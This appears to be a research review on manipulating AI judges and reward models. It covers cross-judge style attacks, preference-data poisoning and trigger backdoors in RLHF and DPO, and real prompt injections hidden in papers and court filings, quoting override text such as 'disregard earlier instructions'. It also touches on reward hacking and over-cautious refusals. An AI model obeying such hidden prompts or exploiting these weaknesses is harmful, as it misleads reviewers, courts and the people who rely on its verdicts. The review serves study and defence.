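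Yang, Hooi and colleagues tested answers that had fooled one judge on the other judges and found mostly low success rates. They also compared changes in style with changes in score for each judge. All five tended to give higher scores to longer answers and to answers with more italics, but other preferences conflicted. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B favoured more special characters, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 penalised them.

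Other studies report more transfer. Alazraki and colleagues trained their generator only on scores from Command R+, but it also raised the scores from three judges not used in training: GPT-3.5 from 7.58 to 8.07, GPT-4o mini from 6.40 to 6.71 and Claude Haiku from 9.02 to 9.44. Each gain was between half and three quarters of the gain with Command R+.

Yang, Sha and colleagues revised papers to raise their ratings from one reviewer model, then had the other models review them. The table gives the average change in rating for a subset of the papers.

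| Revised against | Reviewed by Sonnet 4 | Reviewed by Sonnet 4.5 | Reviewed by GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | +2.27 | +1.07 | +0.53 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | +1.93 | +1.20 | +0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.93 | +0.13 | +0.80 |

The average gain was 1.42 points when the reviewer was the model that had guided the revisions, and 0.88 when it was a different model. The gain also depended on how susceptible the reviewer was. Papers revised against Sonnet 4.5 gained more when Sonnet 4 reviewed them than when Sonnet 4.5 did. The smallest gain, almost zero, was for papers revised against GPT-5-mini and reviewed by Sonnet 4.5.

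The results of Li, Zhang and colleagues fall between these positions, because an attack on an unknown reviewer can still succeed but is less likely to. Their reworded abstracts also worked on some papers when the reviewer was a larger model, a model from another company, or the same model with different instructions. The success rate generally fell, but the average gain among successful attacks stayed about the same.

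Part of the conflict comes from how the studies measure transfer. Yang, Hooi and colleagues start only with attacks that succeeded, so the original judge's success rate is 100 percent by definition. Some of those attacks probably succeeded by chance. If the original judge scored the answers again, its rate would fall below 100 percent, and the drop with other judges would look smaller. Success rates also leave out gains too small to count as successes, while the other two studies report average changes, which include them.

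The attacks also differ. A search on a single answer can exploit a quirk of one judge, such as a tendency to give higher scores to text with special characters. A generator trained on many questions has to find writing habits that raise scores repeatedly, and a revision that makes a paper's contribution sound more important may work on almost any reviewer. This would explain the results, but nobody has tested it by running both kinds of attack on the same texts and judges. Current evidence suggests that someone who does not know the judge can expect a smaller gain on average and can't count on any gain for a particular text.

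Newer judges may also be harder to influence. Alazraki and colleagues used judges from 2024 or earlier, and the five in the 25-attempt study date from 2024 and 2025. Li, Wang and colleagues tested some more recent models. When Opus 4.8 made all six favourable changes, average ratings rose by 0.47 points with GPT-5 mini under the standard instructions, but by only 0.09 with GPT-5.5 and 0.19 with Claude Sonnet 5. On average, Sonnet 5 rated papers with a single kind of change lower than the originals. These rewriters did not search for high scores, so the figures do not show how well a determined attack would work against the same models. The GPT-6 generation has also appeared since.

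### Whether preference training created the weakness

None of these experiments compares a base model with its tuned version as a judge, or compares judges trained on different feedback. They show that an outsider can raise a score, but not where the judge's preference came from. Attacks developed against Qwen3-235B carried over to other judges unusually well, and Yang, Hooi and colleagues guess that this may be because developers had trained those judges on Qwen's output. If so, the judges could have picked up Qwen's stylistic preferences even if no human rater shared them.

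Alazraki and colleagues describe their attack as reverse engineering human preferences, because developers train judges to predict what people prefer. But their raters scored the two sets of answers almost equally, so the generator seems to have found something that raised the judge's scores but not those raters' scores. The judge may still have learned this preference from less careful raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters, for instance, strongly preferred structured answers, and neat structure distinguished the attacked reasoning. The preference could equally have come from another source. Researchers could narrow this down by having the public checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 judge such restyled answers.

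## Attack experiments: planting a bias through training feedback

An outsider who supplies training feedback can in principle teach a judge to reward a new feature, without having to find out which features it already rewards. Comparisons don't record why an answer won, so training rewards any unwanted feature that the winning answers share. An attacker can exploit this by voting for answers that have the feature, but honest votes can also reinforce a feature if it appears mostly in good answers.

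### When the model itself supplies the biased answers

*Alignment Tampering* tests whether training on honest votes can plant a bias. The bias comes from the model being trained, not from a third party, because raters in RLHF usually compare that model's own answers. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B to tie the word "AI" to answer quality. When a prompt contained a certain common phrase, the model tended to write either a helpful answer full of the word or a bad answer without it.

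GPT-4.1 then acted as the rater. When two answers had similar content, it chose the one without "AI" 79.4 percent of the time. But only the winner contained "AI" in 41.2 percent of the resulting comparisons, and only the loser did in 0.1 percent. Twenty people who picked the best and worst answers to about 1,000 prompts produced a similar imbalance, with "AI" only in the winner in 36.1 percent of comparisons and only in the loser in 1.3 percent.

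Training on GPT-4.1's comparisons raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19.4 percent to nearly 100 percent, with both reinforcement learning and DPO. Picking the best of 16 answers (best-of-N sampling) raised it from 20 to 60 percent. Best-of-N sampling also amplified nine other planted biases, including promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike, and propaganda for sexism, populism and militarism.

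Most of this growth came from the word's link with answer quality rather than from a reward for the word itself. In pairs that differed in little except the word, the reward model scored the "AI" version 0.61 points higher on average. Among the trained model's own answers, those with "AI" scored about 8.5 points higher, because the answers without it were so bad. Four public reward models that preferred answers without the word in matched pairs still selected more answers containing it as N grew.

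The quality gap was deliberately extreme, since the bad answers in the training data contained harmful advice. The researchers therefore repeated the test with answers that were only slightly better when they contained "AI". Best-of-16 still raised the word's share from 11 to 33.2 percent. When both kinds of answer were about equally good, the share did not rise.

In a test closer to what an outsider could do, the researchers took two small models that had never learned to link "AI" with quality and trained them against reward models built from the biased comparisons. The word's share rose from 10 to 21.4 percent for Qwen3-4B and from 11 to 15 percent for Llama-3.2-3B. If this test used 500 prompts, as the main experiment did, chance could explain the smaller rise. Biased comparisons can evidently give a new model the bias, but the effect was far weaker than in a model that already had it.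 When only 5 percent of the pairs favoured the word and the rest were ordinary, best-of-N still amplified it about as much as with the full biased set.

The researchers tried three reward model designs meant to resist misleading features. InfoRM is designed to discard information irrelevant to the raters' choices, RRM adds comparisons whose losing answers come from other prompts, and WARM averages several reward models. The table shows the results of reinforcement learning with each design.

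| Design | Highest share of answers with "AI" (percent) | Win rate against the starting model (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | 59 | 64 |
| RRM | 67 | 70 |
| WARM | 100 | over 90 |

The designs that limited the spread of the word also limited the improvement in quality. Collecting new comparisons from each improved model and retraining made the word spread much more slowly by the fifth round, but it also made the answers improve more slowly.

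A detector that looked for two distinct clusters of answers to the same prompt flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the biased model and only two for an ordinary one. It was worse at identifying which prompts triggered the bias, and 56 percent of the prompts it flagged were false alarms.

The researchers deliberately created the link between "AI" and quality, and they leave open whether such links arise in normal training. The spread of "goblin" in OpenAI's models shows that a reward can reinforce an unplanned verbal habit, but in that case the reward itself favoured the word.

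### One user's votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker who, like an ordinary user, could only write prompts and vote on the answers. The attacker prompted the model so that it sometimes gave the answer the attacker wanted, then upvoted that answer. The researchers trained the model on these votes together with ordinary feedback, which changed the model for every user.

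The main tests trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 examples, 200 of them supplied by the attacker. They used KTO, a form of preference training that learns from separate upvotes and downvotes instead of compared pairs. Before training, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal, the "wag", in 5 percent of two-option questions, compared with up to 65 percent afterwards. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34 to 80.7 percent. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed.

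The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It gave its usual answers about the wag and the news even when the attacker supplied 40 percent of 5,000 examples. When the attacker supplied half of 10,000 examples, planted claims appeared in 16 percent of answers. The researchers' poster gives lower figures for large amounts of data, 11 percent for the wag and 8 percent for the news.

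Insecure code was the exception. With the original 200 examples, the model left out a security check in 60 percent of its solutions to open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than adding a claim that contradicts what it has learned. If so, a stylistic habit, which the study did not test, may be easier to plant than a false fact, because the model already writes in many styles.

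The result also depends on the training method. Hillel and colleagues describe the effect under DPO as comparable, but their figures are only 11 percent for two-option questions and 5 percent for open-ended answers.

As few as 100 of the attacker's examples had a statistically significant effect. Most worryingly, the model still chose the false news 73 percent of the time when the researchers mixed in 10,000 ordinary examples. They conclude that the number of malicious votes matters more than their share of the data.

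That conclusion may not carry over to style. Ordinary feedback doesn't involve wags, so it can't counteract the attacker's votes, but nearly every vote has some bearing on length or formatting. Suppose ordinary voters are indifferent to a feature and an attacker who always favours it casts 5 percent of the relevant votes. The feature then wins 52.5 percent of comparisons, almost the same as the slight preference for overused words in Juzek and Ward's experiment. Under the formula for the best policy, with β = 0.05, a 10 percent habit would grow to 45 percent. If the attacker cast 0.1 percent of the votes, it would grow to only 10.4 percent.

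### Earlier experiments on poisoned comparisons

In *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023), Wang, Wu and colleagues used poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, to plant a preference for longer answers. Of these experiments, theirs came closest to planting a linguistic bias. They reversed 5 percent of the labels in a set of safety comparisons. The resulting model gave longer answers than a cleanly trained one to 73.1 percent of prompts, and the average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens.

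Reversing 1 percent of the labels had no such effect, and the attack needed at least 3 percent. It also needed a clean reward model to choose which labels to reverse, and a hired annotator would seldom have one. When the researchers instead reversed labels at random among pairs where the losing answer was longer, the model wrote longer answers to only 57.1 percent of prompts.

Other early work planted a trigger, a phrase that switches on the unwanted behaviour. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) tested the kind of hostile annotator that Casper and colleagues had described. Poisoning 0.5 percent of the comparisons was enough to make a reward model score harmful answers higher when the trigger was present. The policy became harmful only when the poisoned share reached about 5 percent, or 3 percent if the attack covered a single topic.

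DPO may be easier to poison. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, planted a trigger by poisoning 0.5 percent of the comparisons, which they chose using inside knowledge of the model. They needed 4 to 5 percent for a similar effect when they chose the comparisons at random. The attack was far harder without a trigger. In that case, poisoning a carefully selected 25 percent of the data had about the same effect as poisoning a random 50 percent.

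*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) targeted brands and political subjects by adding comparisons that favoured praise or criticism of names such as Coca-Cola and Pfizer. These comparisons made up 1 to 5 percent of the data, and 18 of the 24 attacks changed what the final model wrote. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. The attacker needed more access than someone who only votes on answers, because the attack added whole answers and placed some of them in the instruction data.

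A model's size does not reliably predict its vulnerability. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) poisoned 3 percent of the comparisons for 22 models to make them mention a brand or political subject after a trigger. Averaged over four targets, mentions rose by less than 1 percentage point for Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14B. Mentions rose by 12 points for the larger of two Llama 2 models and by 67 for the smaller, but among the Qwen 2.5 models, the 14-billion-parameter version was more vulnerable than the 7-billion one.

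These percentages come from experiments with small models and particular datasets, so they are not general thresholds. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds false comparisons may need many of them. For an attacker who wants to plant a general preference for long answers, the most relevant figure is probably the 3 percent that Wang and colleagues needed, because the trigger experiments concern behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present.

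### How closely the experiments resemble real training

Whether an outsider could supply 3 or 5 percent of the comparisons depends on who provides the feedback. About 40 contractors ranked answers for InstructGPT. If they had shared the work equally, each would have supplied 2.5 percent of the rankings, so two working together could have reached 5 percent. One user of a popular chatbot would supply a tiny fraction of its votes. Models now also provide many comparisons, which reduces the share that any human rater controls.

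Attackers can also plant a bias through public datasets, which developers often reuse to save money, as Baumgärtner and colleagues point out. One of the two datasets the researchers poisoned consists of preferences inferred from votes on Reddit. The planted answers closely resembled the originals, which made them hard to detect automatically.

Developers can filter feedback, pool it across many people and give it a low weight, but most of these experiments omit these defences. Rando and Tramèr assume that nobody checks the labels, and say that poisoning 5 percent of the data may be impractical. They suspect that RLHF resists smaller attacks because it already has to cope with frequent disagreement between honest annotators. They warn that the risk could grow if developers automatically train on feedback from millions of untrusted users.

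Hillel and colleagues used voting records they built themselves rather than attacking a deployed system. Their "ordinary" feedback came from GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback, not from users. Prompting got GPT-5 to give the wanted answer 43 percent of the time, but they did not train it on any votes. They acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not evaluate.

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o rollback gives some information about how users' votes were pooled and weighted. The votes were one of several reward signals, so a malicious user's votes would compete with other users' votes and with signals that don't depend on votes. But the rollback also suggests that the combined votes of many users can outweigh those other signals.

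Some attackers would not have to get past these defences. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025), the attacker is the company that runs the training, which has much more power than a user or contractor. It reverses the labels on a chosen topic. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers uses no outside preference labels, as *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes, so a false voter has no labels to corrupt. But this kind of training can't replace human feedback on qualities that can't be checked automatically, such as tone.

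### Whether a planted bias changes verdicts

A planted bias could help someone whose text a model later judges, but only if it affects the model's verdicts as well as its writing. Planted biases do affect the verdicts of reward models. The reward model in *Alignment Tampering* preferred the version with "AI" in 76.9 percent of matched pairs written by a different model. In one of the datasets that Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned, reward models preferred answers praising the target to the original winning answers 95.2 percent of the time, up from 30.5 percent with clean data.

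The planted preference for length was weaker than the change in the policy's writing suggests. Wang and colleagues raised the share of test pairs in which the reward model preferred the longer answer from 41.5 to 50.2 percent. This removed the model's lean towards shorter answers but did not create a clear preference for longer ones. Poisoning can also make a reward model less reliable. *SAFER* (2025) reversed between 0.5 and 5 percent of the labels, which made small reward models worse at judging safety.

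There is much less evidence on LLM judges. Neither *Alignment Tampering* nor Hillel and colleagues had a tuned model grade essays, papers or other models' answers. The two-option questions about wags and financial news come closest, because the model had to choose between texts it had not just written. But it had to pick the correct statement, not the better-written one, and the false statements expressed the same claims the attacker had planted.

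In those tests, the attack changed the model's choices far more than its open-ended answers. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used DPO with 10 percent poisoned comparisons to plant a negative attitude towards AI, and found a similar gap. The models learned to give the planted answers a higher probability than the alternatives, but their written answers to new prompts only partly reflected this. A developer who checked only a model's writing could therefore miss a planted bias that affects its choices.

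## Manipulation reported in real use

In November 2026, the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a paper whose authors had hidden an instruction to AI reviewers in the text. Courts in Brazil and the United States found similar instructions in legal filings the same year. These cases show that people try to manipulate AI readers outside the laboratory, but hidden instructions are prompt injections, so the cases do not show that anyone has exploited a learned preference for style.

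### Hidden instructions in papers

Five researchers at Northeast Forestry University in China wrote the retracted paper for *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026). Its data-availability statement included hidden text, in white one-point type, telling any AI reviewer to disregard earlier instructions, praise the paper, avoid criticism and recommend acceptance.

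Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor at Concordia University, drew public attention to the paper, and its publisher, Taylor & Francis, investigated. The authors confirmed that they had added the prompt to a revised version, which suggests that they hoped to influence a later round of review. Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reports that the publisher found a breach of its editorial policies.

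Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden, found another case by searching Google Scholar for typical injection prompts, opening a preprint and searching its PDF for the word "Ignore" (Retraction Watch, *‘Give this paper a good review’*, 2026). A tiny text box inside a figure, in the same colour as the graph, contained a request for "a balanced but ultimately good review". The journal version did not contain the box. Brown's method finds only prompts with predictable wording, so it can't show how many others there are.

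Earlier cases were found in 2025. One count identified 17 preprints linked to 14 institutions, while the researcher Zhicheng Lin discussed 18 manuscripts. Some researchers have suggested that hidden prompts could trap reviewers who use AI without permission. Lin replied that prompts which consistently ask for a positive verdict look more like attempts to influence the review. A trap could ask for an unusual word, which would expose the reviewer without helping the author. South Korea has since issued guidelines that ban hidden prompts, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026).

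### Hidden instructions in court filings

In August 2026, Judge Walter Spader of the Connecticut Superior Court sanctioned a self-represented plaintiff whose filings contained instructions in tiny white text for any AI model to make its output agree with the filing and help reverse an earlier ruling against him. According to *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Harris Beach Murtha, the judge noticed odd stretches of white space while reading the filings on paper.

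The judge warned the plaintiff about concealed text and called a hearing. The plaintiff then hid more messages, including "hi 🙂 i hope yo ucant see me". At the hearing, he said that the original instruction was meant to audit whether the court's AI was reading his filings, and that the later messages were a joke. The judge let the case continue but took away his right to file electronically, so he now has to bring every document to the clerk's office on paper.

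Judge Spader found no earlier American decision on such conduct and looked to a labour court in Parauapebas, in northern Brazil. The judge there had fined two lawyers over a hidden command in a petition. Sofia (2026) reports in *Justiça dos EUA cita caso brasileiro sobre tentativa de manipular inteligência artificial* that the fine was R$84,000, or about $16,000. Tom's Hardware reports in *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* that the command called for superficial legal scrutiny. Marques says in *Prompt injection* that the command was found by Galileu, an AI tool that helps staff in Brazil's labour courts draft rulings.

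Brazil's Supreme Court detected its first case in September. The court's IT staff built the tool that found it, according to Agência Brasil's *Zanin manda investigar uso de IA para burlar sistema do STF* (2026). The lawyer admitted hiding the text and said the client had not known. Two justices voted to fine the lawyer R$3,242, and one of them, Cristiano Zanin, also notified the bar association and federal prosecutors (Macia, *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*, 2026).

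Days later, Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined another lawyer R$5,000, according to *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* (Pontes, 2026). *Moraes multa advogado por incluir comando oculto em petição para burlar IA* (Ferreira Júnior, 2026) gives the text hidden in the petition as "Negar todos os comandos do GPT", roughly "Refuse all GPT commands". Taken literally, this would stop a model from helping the court at all, rather than make it favour the lawyer's client.

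Other Brazilian courts have found more cases. *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (Tavares, 2026) described cases in São Paulo, Pará and Paraíba in June. *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026) reported that the Superior Court of Justice had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings by November. Without knowing how many filings were searched, we can infer little about how common the practice is. Brazil may report more cases than other countries partly because its courts have tools that look for them.

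Brazilian institutions now treat the problem as more than isolated incidents. In a technical note, the National Council of Justice, CNJ (2026), welcomed a proposed programme that would manage prompt injection as a continuing security risk. A note from the Minas Gerais courts, CIJMG (2026), treats citing a case that a chatbot invented as negligence, but hiding a prompt as a deliberate act that amounts to procedural fraud.

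### What the hidden text does and doesn't exploit

White text in a PDF reaches a model because text-extraction software ignores colour and size. Judge Spader noted that the model then reads it in the same stream as the user's instructions. The Connecticut plaintiff asked for agreement, but a model that complied would have been following an instruction rather than being sycophantic.

The first Supreme Court case is harder to classify. The lawyer hid the same passage twice, under a heading about "strong arguments" for granting the appeal. The passage was more than 400 words long and also suggested the outcome. A model might treat that suggestion as an instruction, but it might also find the arguments persuasive or give them more weight because they were repeated. Either way, the lawyer added hidden content rather than changing the style of the existing text. The tactic would be unfair even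 if every argument were sound, because the other side couldn't answer arguments it couldn't see.

None of these reports shows that a hidden prompt changed a verdict. The Connecticut judge was reading on paper, Galileu exposed the command in the labour case, and Zanin said he does not use AI in his analyses. Lin likewise notes that we cannot tell from the prompts in the 2025 papers how often a review changed. However, failed attempts are probably more likely to come to light, because a prompt that works may produce a favourable summary or review that nobody thinks to question.

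Experiments suggest that some attempts could succeed. Tomorrow's Publisher describes a study in *JAMA Network Open* that simulated medical peer review and found that hidden instructions raised the scores from three AI systems. In some conditions, the systems went from never recommending acceptance to almost always recommending it. When lawyers tried hidden text on various models, some models quickly pointed it out and others did not, according to Masnick and Moody in *prompt injection*, a collection of Techdirt posts.

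### Changing the visible text

None of the cases above is a confirmed example of manipulation by style alone. That is weak evidence that it's rare, because restyling is much harder to detect than hidden text. There is hardly any innocent reason to put white one-point type in a data-availability statement, but an author may describe the work's novelty more boldly just to impress human reviewers, and an applicant may turn a paragraph into bullet points to make it easier to read.

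If an author had a model write 20 abstracts and submitted the highest-scoring one, the submitted file would contain no trace of the attack. To prove that it had happened, an investigator would need earlier drafts, chat logs or a confession. To show that it had worked, they would also need repeated reviews of the original and new versions by the same model under the same instructions. A journal that has only the final manuscript cannot establish either.

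Advice on writing for AI readers is easier to find than evidence that it works. Consultants selling "generative engine optimisation" promise to make websites more likely to appear in AI search answers, and CV services promise to get applicants past automated screening. Both have a reason to exaggerate. Their advice also tends to combine changes in wording with changes in content, such as adding statistics or missing qualifications. If an AI search engine cites a page more often after such changes, the new information may be responsible rather than the wording.

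Manipulation is also hard to identify because it depends on intent. In the hiring experiments by Xu and colleagues, model judges often preferred CV summaries that a model had polished. An applicant who uses a chatbot only to correct their English could therefore gain the same advantage as one who is trying to exploit the screener. A rival could lose an interview in either case, but only the second applicant is manipulating the screener.

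Researchers might learn more from groups of texts than from individual ones. They could compare submissions to a conference before and after it announces AI reviews, using similar conferences without AI reviews as a control. The control is needed because more authors use chatbots to write each year, which could also increase the features that models reward. If those features increased clearly more at the conference with AI reviews, that would suggest that authors were adapting to the AI reviewers, but it would not show which authors.

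### How much depends on AI reviews

People have more reason to tune their writing for AI when its judgements matter more. The AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) calls this the largest deployment to date. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the system, which used GPT-5, produced all the reviews in less than 24 hours.

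Each of those papers also had at least two human reviews, which limited what an author could gain by manipulating the AI one. In a survey after the conference, about one in seven of the committee members and chairs who responded said an AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper, and more than half said it had not. These answers are self-reported, and some of the changes may have been for the worse. Still, rewording an abstract with a model costs so little that even a small chance of a better result could justify it.

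Reviewers also use AI unofficially. Verma cites a survey in which more than half of researchers said they had used AI tools while reviewing papers, though the figure covers any use of such tools, including uses other than deciding the verdict. This helps explain why someone would hide a prompt in a paper for a journal that has no AI reviewer of its own. An author can't know whether a human reviewer will paste the manuscript into a chatbot, and the prompt does the author no harm unless somebody notices it.

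An author gains little by manipulating a reviewer that accepts nearly everything. Verma and colleagues had six OpenAI models review 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and o3-mini accepted almost all of them, while o3 and GPT-5 accepted nearly two thirds. Verma and colleagues compare these rates with the conference's real acceptance rate of less than 25 percent. That comparison is fair only if the 137 manuscripts were typical of all submissions. Authors would have more reason to manipulate such models if editors used their scores to rank papers, because a small gain in score could then move a paper past its competitors.

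### Good reviews of honest papers

King and Worthington make the best case for using AI reviewers despite these risks. They took 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review drafts before authors submit them to a journal. The 134 human reviews of these papers set a high standard. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88 percent rated theirs as high or very high quality.

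Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions, one with the human reviewers' guidelines and no tools, and the other with a specially written prompt and web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the AI reviews with the human ones, and former journal editors judged a sample. The AI reviews did much better than the human ones on every measure. They contained no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

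A model judge may favour model-written text, as Laurito and colleagues found. Choosing a judge from a different company doesn't remove a preference that many models share, so King and Worthington also ran the comparison with human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. The former editors, who are a more independent check, also preferred the AI reviews. Earlier comparisons gave mixed results. Human reviewers of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, but two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

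The study gives good reason to think that a strong model can review an honest paper well, but it doesn't test what happens when an author tries to manipulate the model. King and Worthington list that risk among the known worries about AI reviewing. The authors in their sample were writing for human experts, so they had little reason to tune their papers for Claude. The service is also meant to help authors improve their drafts, not to decide which papers to accept.

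A reviewer can write accurate, useful comments and still give an inflated rating, and in the restyling experiments, bolder claims raised some models' ratings. If King and Worthington's human and AI reviewers also rated original and restyled versions of each paper, the results would show whether people are harder to sway than AI reviewers.

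## Tests of remedies

The obvious remedy for a reward model that overvalues long answers is to penalize length, but training may then raise the score in another way, a problem Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. Features such as length, confidence and flattery tend to occur together, and each can carry some information about quality, so a reward model may learn to reward several of them. A penalty on one leaves the others rewarded, and the policy may raise its score through a feature that nobody is measuring.

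Some of these links appear in models' own writing. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a personal dispute. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and posts. Rewarding brevity could therefore also favour flattery. But this is only a correlation, and it disappeared when the researchers measured sycophancy by the same model's separate verdict on who was at fault.

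### A length penalty and its side effects

To see whether substitution happens in training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on the reward

r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens in y) / 100,

where r is the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting with four random seeds. With λ = 8, an answer 100 tokens longer than its rival needs 8 more points from the reward model to break even.

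They then tested the models on two sets of 1,000 questions. One was from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, where the models had to answer in their own words and state how likely each answer was to be right. The other was from MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
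| Stated confidence (percent) | 81 | 80 | 82 | 84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy (percent) | 56 | 56 | 52 | 41 |
| MMLU accuracy (percent) | 60 | 61 | 61 | 62 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but with λ = 8 the model became more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA. Its stated confidence also predicted less well which answers were right. None of this happened with λ = 0, so the penalty caused these changes, not reinforcement learning in general. Sycophancy, measured by how often the model gave up a correct answer when challenged, showed no clear trend.

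The evidence that the policy swapped length for confidence is weaker. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, but 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty removed hedging, which reward models score lower anyway. They did not check whether the reward model rewarded confidence in these answers, or whether the penalised models declined to answer more often. The size of the drop in accuracy is also uncertain, because the 95 percent confidence interval for accuracy with λ = 8 runs from 29 to 52 percent.

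The strongest penalty was also stronger than necessary. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, and λ = 4 was enough to reverse that. The side effects at λ = 4 were small and close to the margin of error. Lamparth and colleagues think more runs would have confirmed them, but it is also possible that a mild penalty does little harm.

An earlier study used the same kind of penalty with three other models. The judge's preference for the penalised models still declined late in training, and their remaining fault was over-cautious refusal. The study did not compare their refusals with those of an unpenalised model, so it is only weak evidence of substitution.

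### What a remedy can do

Lamparth and colleagues classify the result of a remedy by what happens to the policy's true quality and to the unwanted features that the remedy did not target:

| True quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

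They count the λ = 8 runs as harmful substitution because they measure quality by TriviaQA accuracy. If they used MMLU instead, the same runs would count as neutral substitution.

A penalty can overcorrect because it is too large, in which case a smaller one will help. It can also overcorrect because the feature it penalizes carried useful information, in which case no version of the penalty improves on leaving the reward alone. One early remedy balanced the training comparisons so that longer answers didn't win more often than shorter ones. On one dataset, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, little better than guessing.

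### Why a fixed test set is not enough

Developers usually check a repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can always distinguish success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer.

The proof uses answers with three features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds up all three, although only quality matters, and the remedy removes length from the sum. The cases use the same test answers and scores, and differ only in how the length of the starting policy's answers correlates with their confidence and quality.

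Suppose that each feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that confidence and quality are uncorrelated. The exponential tilt then raises average quality by (1 + ρ)/β, where ρ is the correlation between length and quality in the starting policy's answers. The 1 comes from the reward for quality itself, and the ρ from the reward for length, which pulls quality along with it. Removing length from the reward therefore changes average quality by −ρ/β. The same reasoning applies to confidence. The proof uses four starting policies:

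| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | None | +0.5/β | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5/β | +0.5/β | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | Slightly positive | −0.5/β | Slightly negative | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | None | −0.5/β | Overcorrection |

A fixed test gives the same result in all four rows. Adding questions or measuring more features of the test answers does not help, because the test set contains no information about which answers the policy will write after training.

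In the third row, confidence falls, yet the outcome counts as substitution because the definition includes any change in an untargeted feature. Substitution ordinarily means that another bias grows. The proof still holds under that narrower meaning, because reversing the sign of the correlation between length and confidence makes confidence rise instead.

The theorem shows that a fixed test can mislead, but not how often. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results from best-of-N sampling and 0.61 with results from reinforcement learning. A fixed test is therefore reasonable for discarding bad reward models but not reliable enough to confirm that a repair worked.

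The positive result is that testers can identify the outcome if they also examine answers from policies trained with the original and the repaired reward, comparing the two policies on the average of each unwanted feature and on average true quality. This follows almost directly from the definitions. The difficulty is practical, because testers seldom have a reliable measure of true quality and can only find changes in features they thought to measure.

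### A protocol for testing a remedy

Lamparth and colleagues turn the theory into recommendations for anyone who proposes a remedy:

- Use the original and the repaired reward model in best-of-N sampling or a short training run, and compare the resulting answers.
- Measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy in those answers, whichever of them the remedy targets.
- Judge quality by a method that does not share the reward model's standards.
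- Report how widely the reward scores spread before and after the repair, because a change of scale acts like a change in β.
- Repeat the test with at least two starting policies from different model families.
- Estimate the bias on at least two sets of data, such as one labelled by people and one by models.
- If quality does not improve, try weaker versions of the remedy to find out whether the correction was merely too strong.

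The protocol is affordable for small models, but repeating full training runs for a frontier model would cost far more. Lamparth and colleagues ran their local experiments on a single rented GPU. Their length-penalty experiment met only part of the protocol because it used one starting policy and one reward model.

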